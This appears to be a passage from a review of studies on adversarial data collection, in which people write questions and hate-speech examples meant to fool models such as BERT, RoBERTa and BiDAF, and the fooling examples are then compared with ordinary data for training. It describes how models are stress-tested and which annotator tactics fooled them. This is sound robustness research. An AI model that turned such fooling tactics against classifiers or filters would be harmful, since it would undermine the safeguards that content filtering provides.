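When trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve datasets, and by more than ten points on six. Adding the questions that fooled a model to the existing training questions made RoBERTa perform worse.

On tests written to fool a model, however, training on fooling questions worked better than training on ordinary ones. On the *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on fooling questions answered 21.9 percent exactly right, compared with 12.8 percent for one trained on ordinary questions. On DROP, the only one of the twelve outside datasets that Kaushik and colleagues identify as adversarial, the scores were 34.1 percent and 24.4 percent.

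The researchers assigned workers at random, so they can attribute the differences between the questions to the presence of a model. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of the ones that fooled BERT. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 159. Writers in *Beat the AI* had avoided such questions too. Training a model only on the fooling questions therefore gives it fewer examples of questions that are common elsewhere.

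On nearly every outside dataset, a random sample of all the adversarial questions was better training data than the questions that fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. Wrong answers from the question writers may be another reason, since they make up a larger share of apparent successes than of all submissions, and validators checked only about 20 percent of the questions. The bonus didn't depend on that check, but the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who failed it too often.

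Nie and colleagues found instead that verified fooling examples were much more valuable for training than unverified ones. The two findings are compatible because the fooling examples in Nie and colleagues' study had passed validation, and the test sets consisted entirely of examples selected in the same way.

### Stronger targets and narrower data

*Beat the AI* shows how the choice of target affects the training data. The table gives RoBERTa's overlap scores after training on 10,000 questions of each kind, with one column for each test set.

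| Trained on | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Questions written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

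Models trained on questions written to fool a stronger model did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions. Questions written to fool BiDAF, the weakest target, were the best training data overall. They even helped on Natural Questions, whose questions weren't written to fool a model. On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, training on the BiDAF questions helped almost as much as training on the RoBERTa set's own questions.

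Mixing in ordinary data removed the loss. When RoBERTa was trained on the full SQuAD training set plus the questions written to fool RoBERTa, it scored 86.5 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone. Its score on the questions written to fool RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9. Adding the other two adversarial sets to the training data raised that score to 52.7, still far below the human score of 73.7.

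BiDAF learned almost nothing from the questions written to fool it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on that test, compared with 15.7 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. BERT and RoBERTa learned a great deal from the same questions, so the problem was not just the data. When a tactic still works after retraining, it may be because the model is unable to learn from the examples.

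### Four rounds on hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had people write new examples against retrained models, a step Bartolo and colleagues didn't take in *Beat the AI*. Over four rounds, twenty trained annotators wrote more than 41,000 hateful and harmless entries, and the researchers retrained a RoBERTa hate speech classifier after each round. The classifier misjudged 54.7 percent of entries in the first round, 34.3 percent in the second, 27.8 percent in the third and 27.7 percent in the fourth.

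These figures aren't fully comparable because, from the second round on, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, and annotators wrote them without seeing the classifier's answers. The annotators also became more skilled, so Vidgen and colleagues think the rates may understate the improvement. The classifier's scores on the fixed round 4 test support this, but only after the second round. The original classifier and the one retrained on round 1 both scored about 61 out of 100, and adding round 2 to the training data raised the score to 75.

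For round 2, the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses of such classifiers and introduced the label-reversing edits, which the round 4 test also contains. They repeated the round 2 examples a hundred times in training so that the much larger older collection wouldn't outweigh them. Without any repetition, the score was 72, so most of the gain came from the new examples.

Some annotators reused one sentence, changing only the group it mentioned. The classifier quickly learned to recognise the pattern, and the researchers banned it. The classifier also performed substantially worse on text from annotators whose work it hadn't trained on. With a small team, a tactic can seem to have stopped working when the model has only learned how those annotators write.

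The classifier also improved on HateCheck, a separate set of 29 tests covering different kinds of hateful and harmless text. Kiela and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 60 percent before the first round to 94 percent for the final target model. Vidgen and colleagues give the final figure as 95 percent, but their results of 95 percent on hateful texts and 93 percent on harmless ones combine to 94. They warn that the list of weaknesses given to annotators overlaps with what HateCheck tests. They also found 21 entries that match HateCheck texts apart from capital letters and punctuation. Those entries are too few to explain the gain, but the overlap in tactics could explain a good part of it.

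### Why training helps in some studies and not in others

These results conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues found a benefit on new examples about the same ten passages, but none on other datasets. Kaushik and colleagues tested mostly on other datasets and found a loss. They would have found a benefit too if they had tested only on adversarial questions.

The number of rounds matters too, but probably not by itself. In the twenty-round study, ordinary examples were also better at first, and adversarial ones overtook them only when there were a few hundred per passage. Kaushik and colleagues had about three per passage. The later gain didn't require retraining the target model, since examples written against an unchanging model eventually overtook the ordinary ones too. A varied and difficult collection may need to be large before a model can learn its patterns.

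The models in the twenty-round study had also trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER before any adversarial examples, so they had already learned the ordinary cases. The largest losses occurred when models trained only on fooling examples. Kiela and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of data, which fits the results from *Beat the AI*. Kaushik and colleagues' table shows that mixing doesn't always prevent harm, especially if researchers keep only the questions that fooled the model.

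Whether to accept worse performance on ordinary text depends on what the system is for. People who post hateful content try to get it past filters, so examples written to fool a classifier resemble some of the posts it will have to classify. People who ask questions about an encyclopedia article usually just want an answer, and a model trained mainly on trick questions may serve them worse.

All of these studies trained models from 2020 or earlier on a single task, so their figures don't apply directly to a large general model of 2025 or 2026. Such a model has been trained on a lot of ordinary text, which may prevent the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found. But a model trained on the car-wash question, for instance, might only have memorised the answer, so researchers would also need to test it on the variants about new tyres and a gift card.
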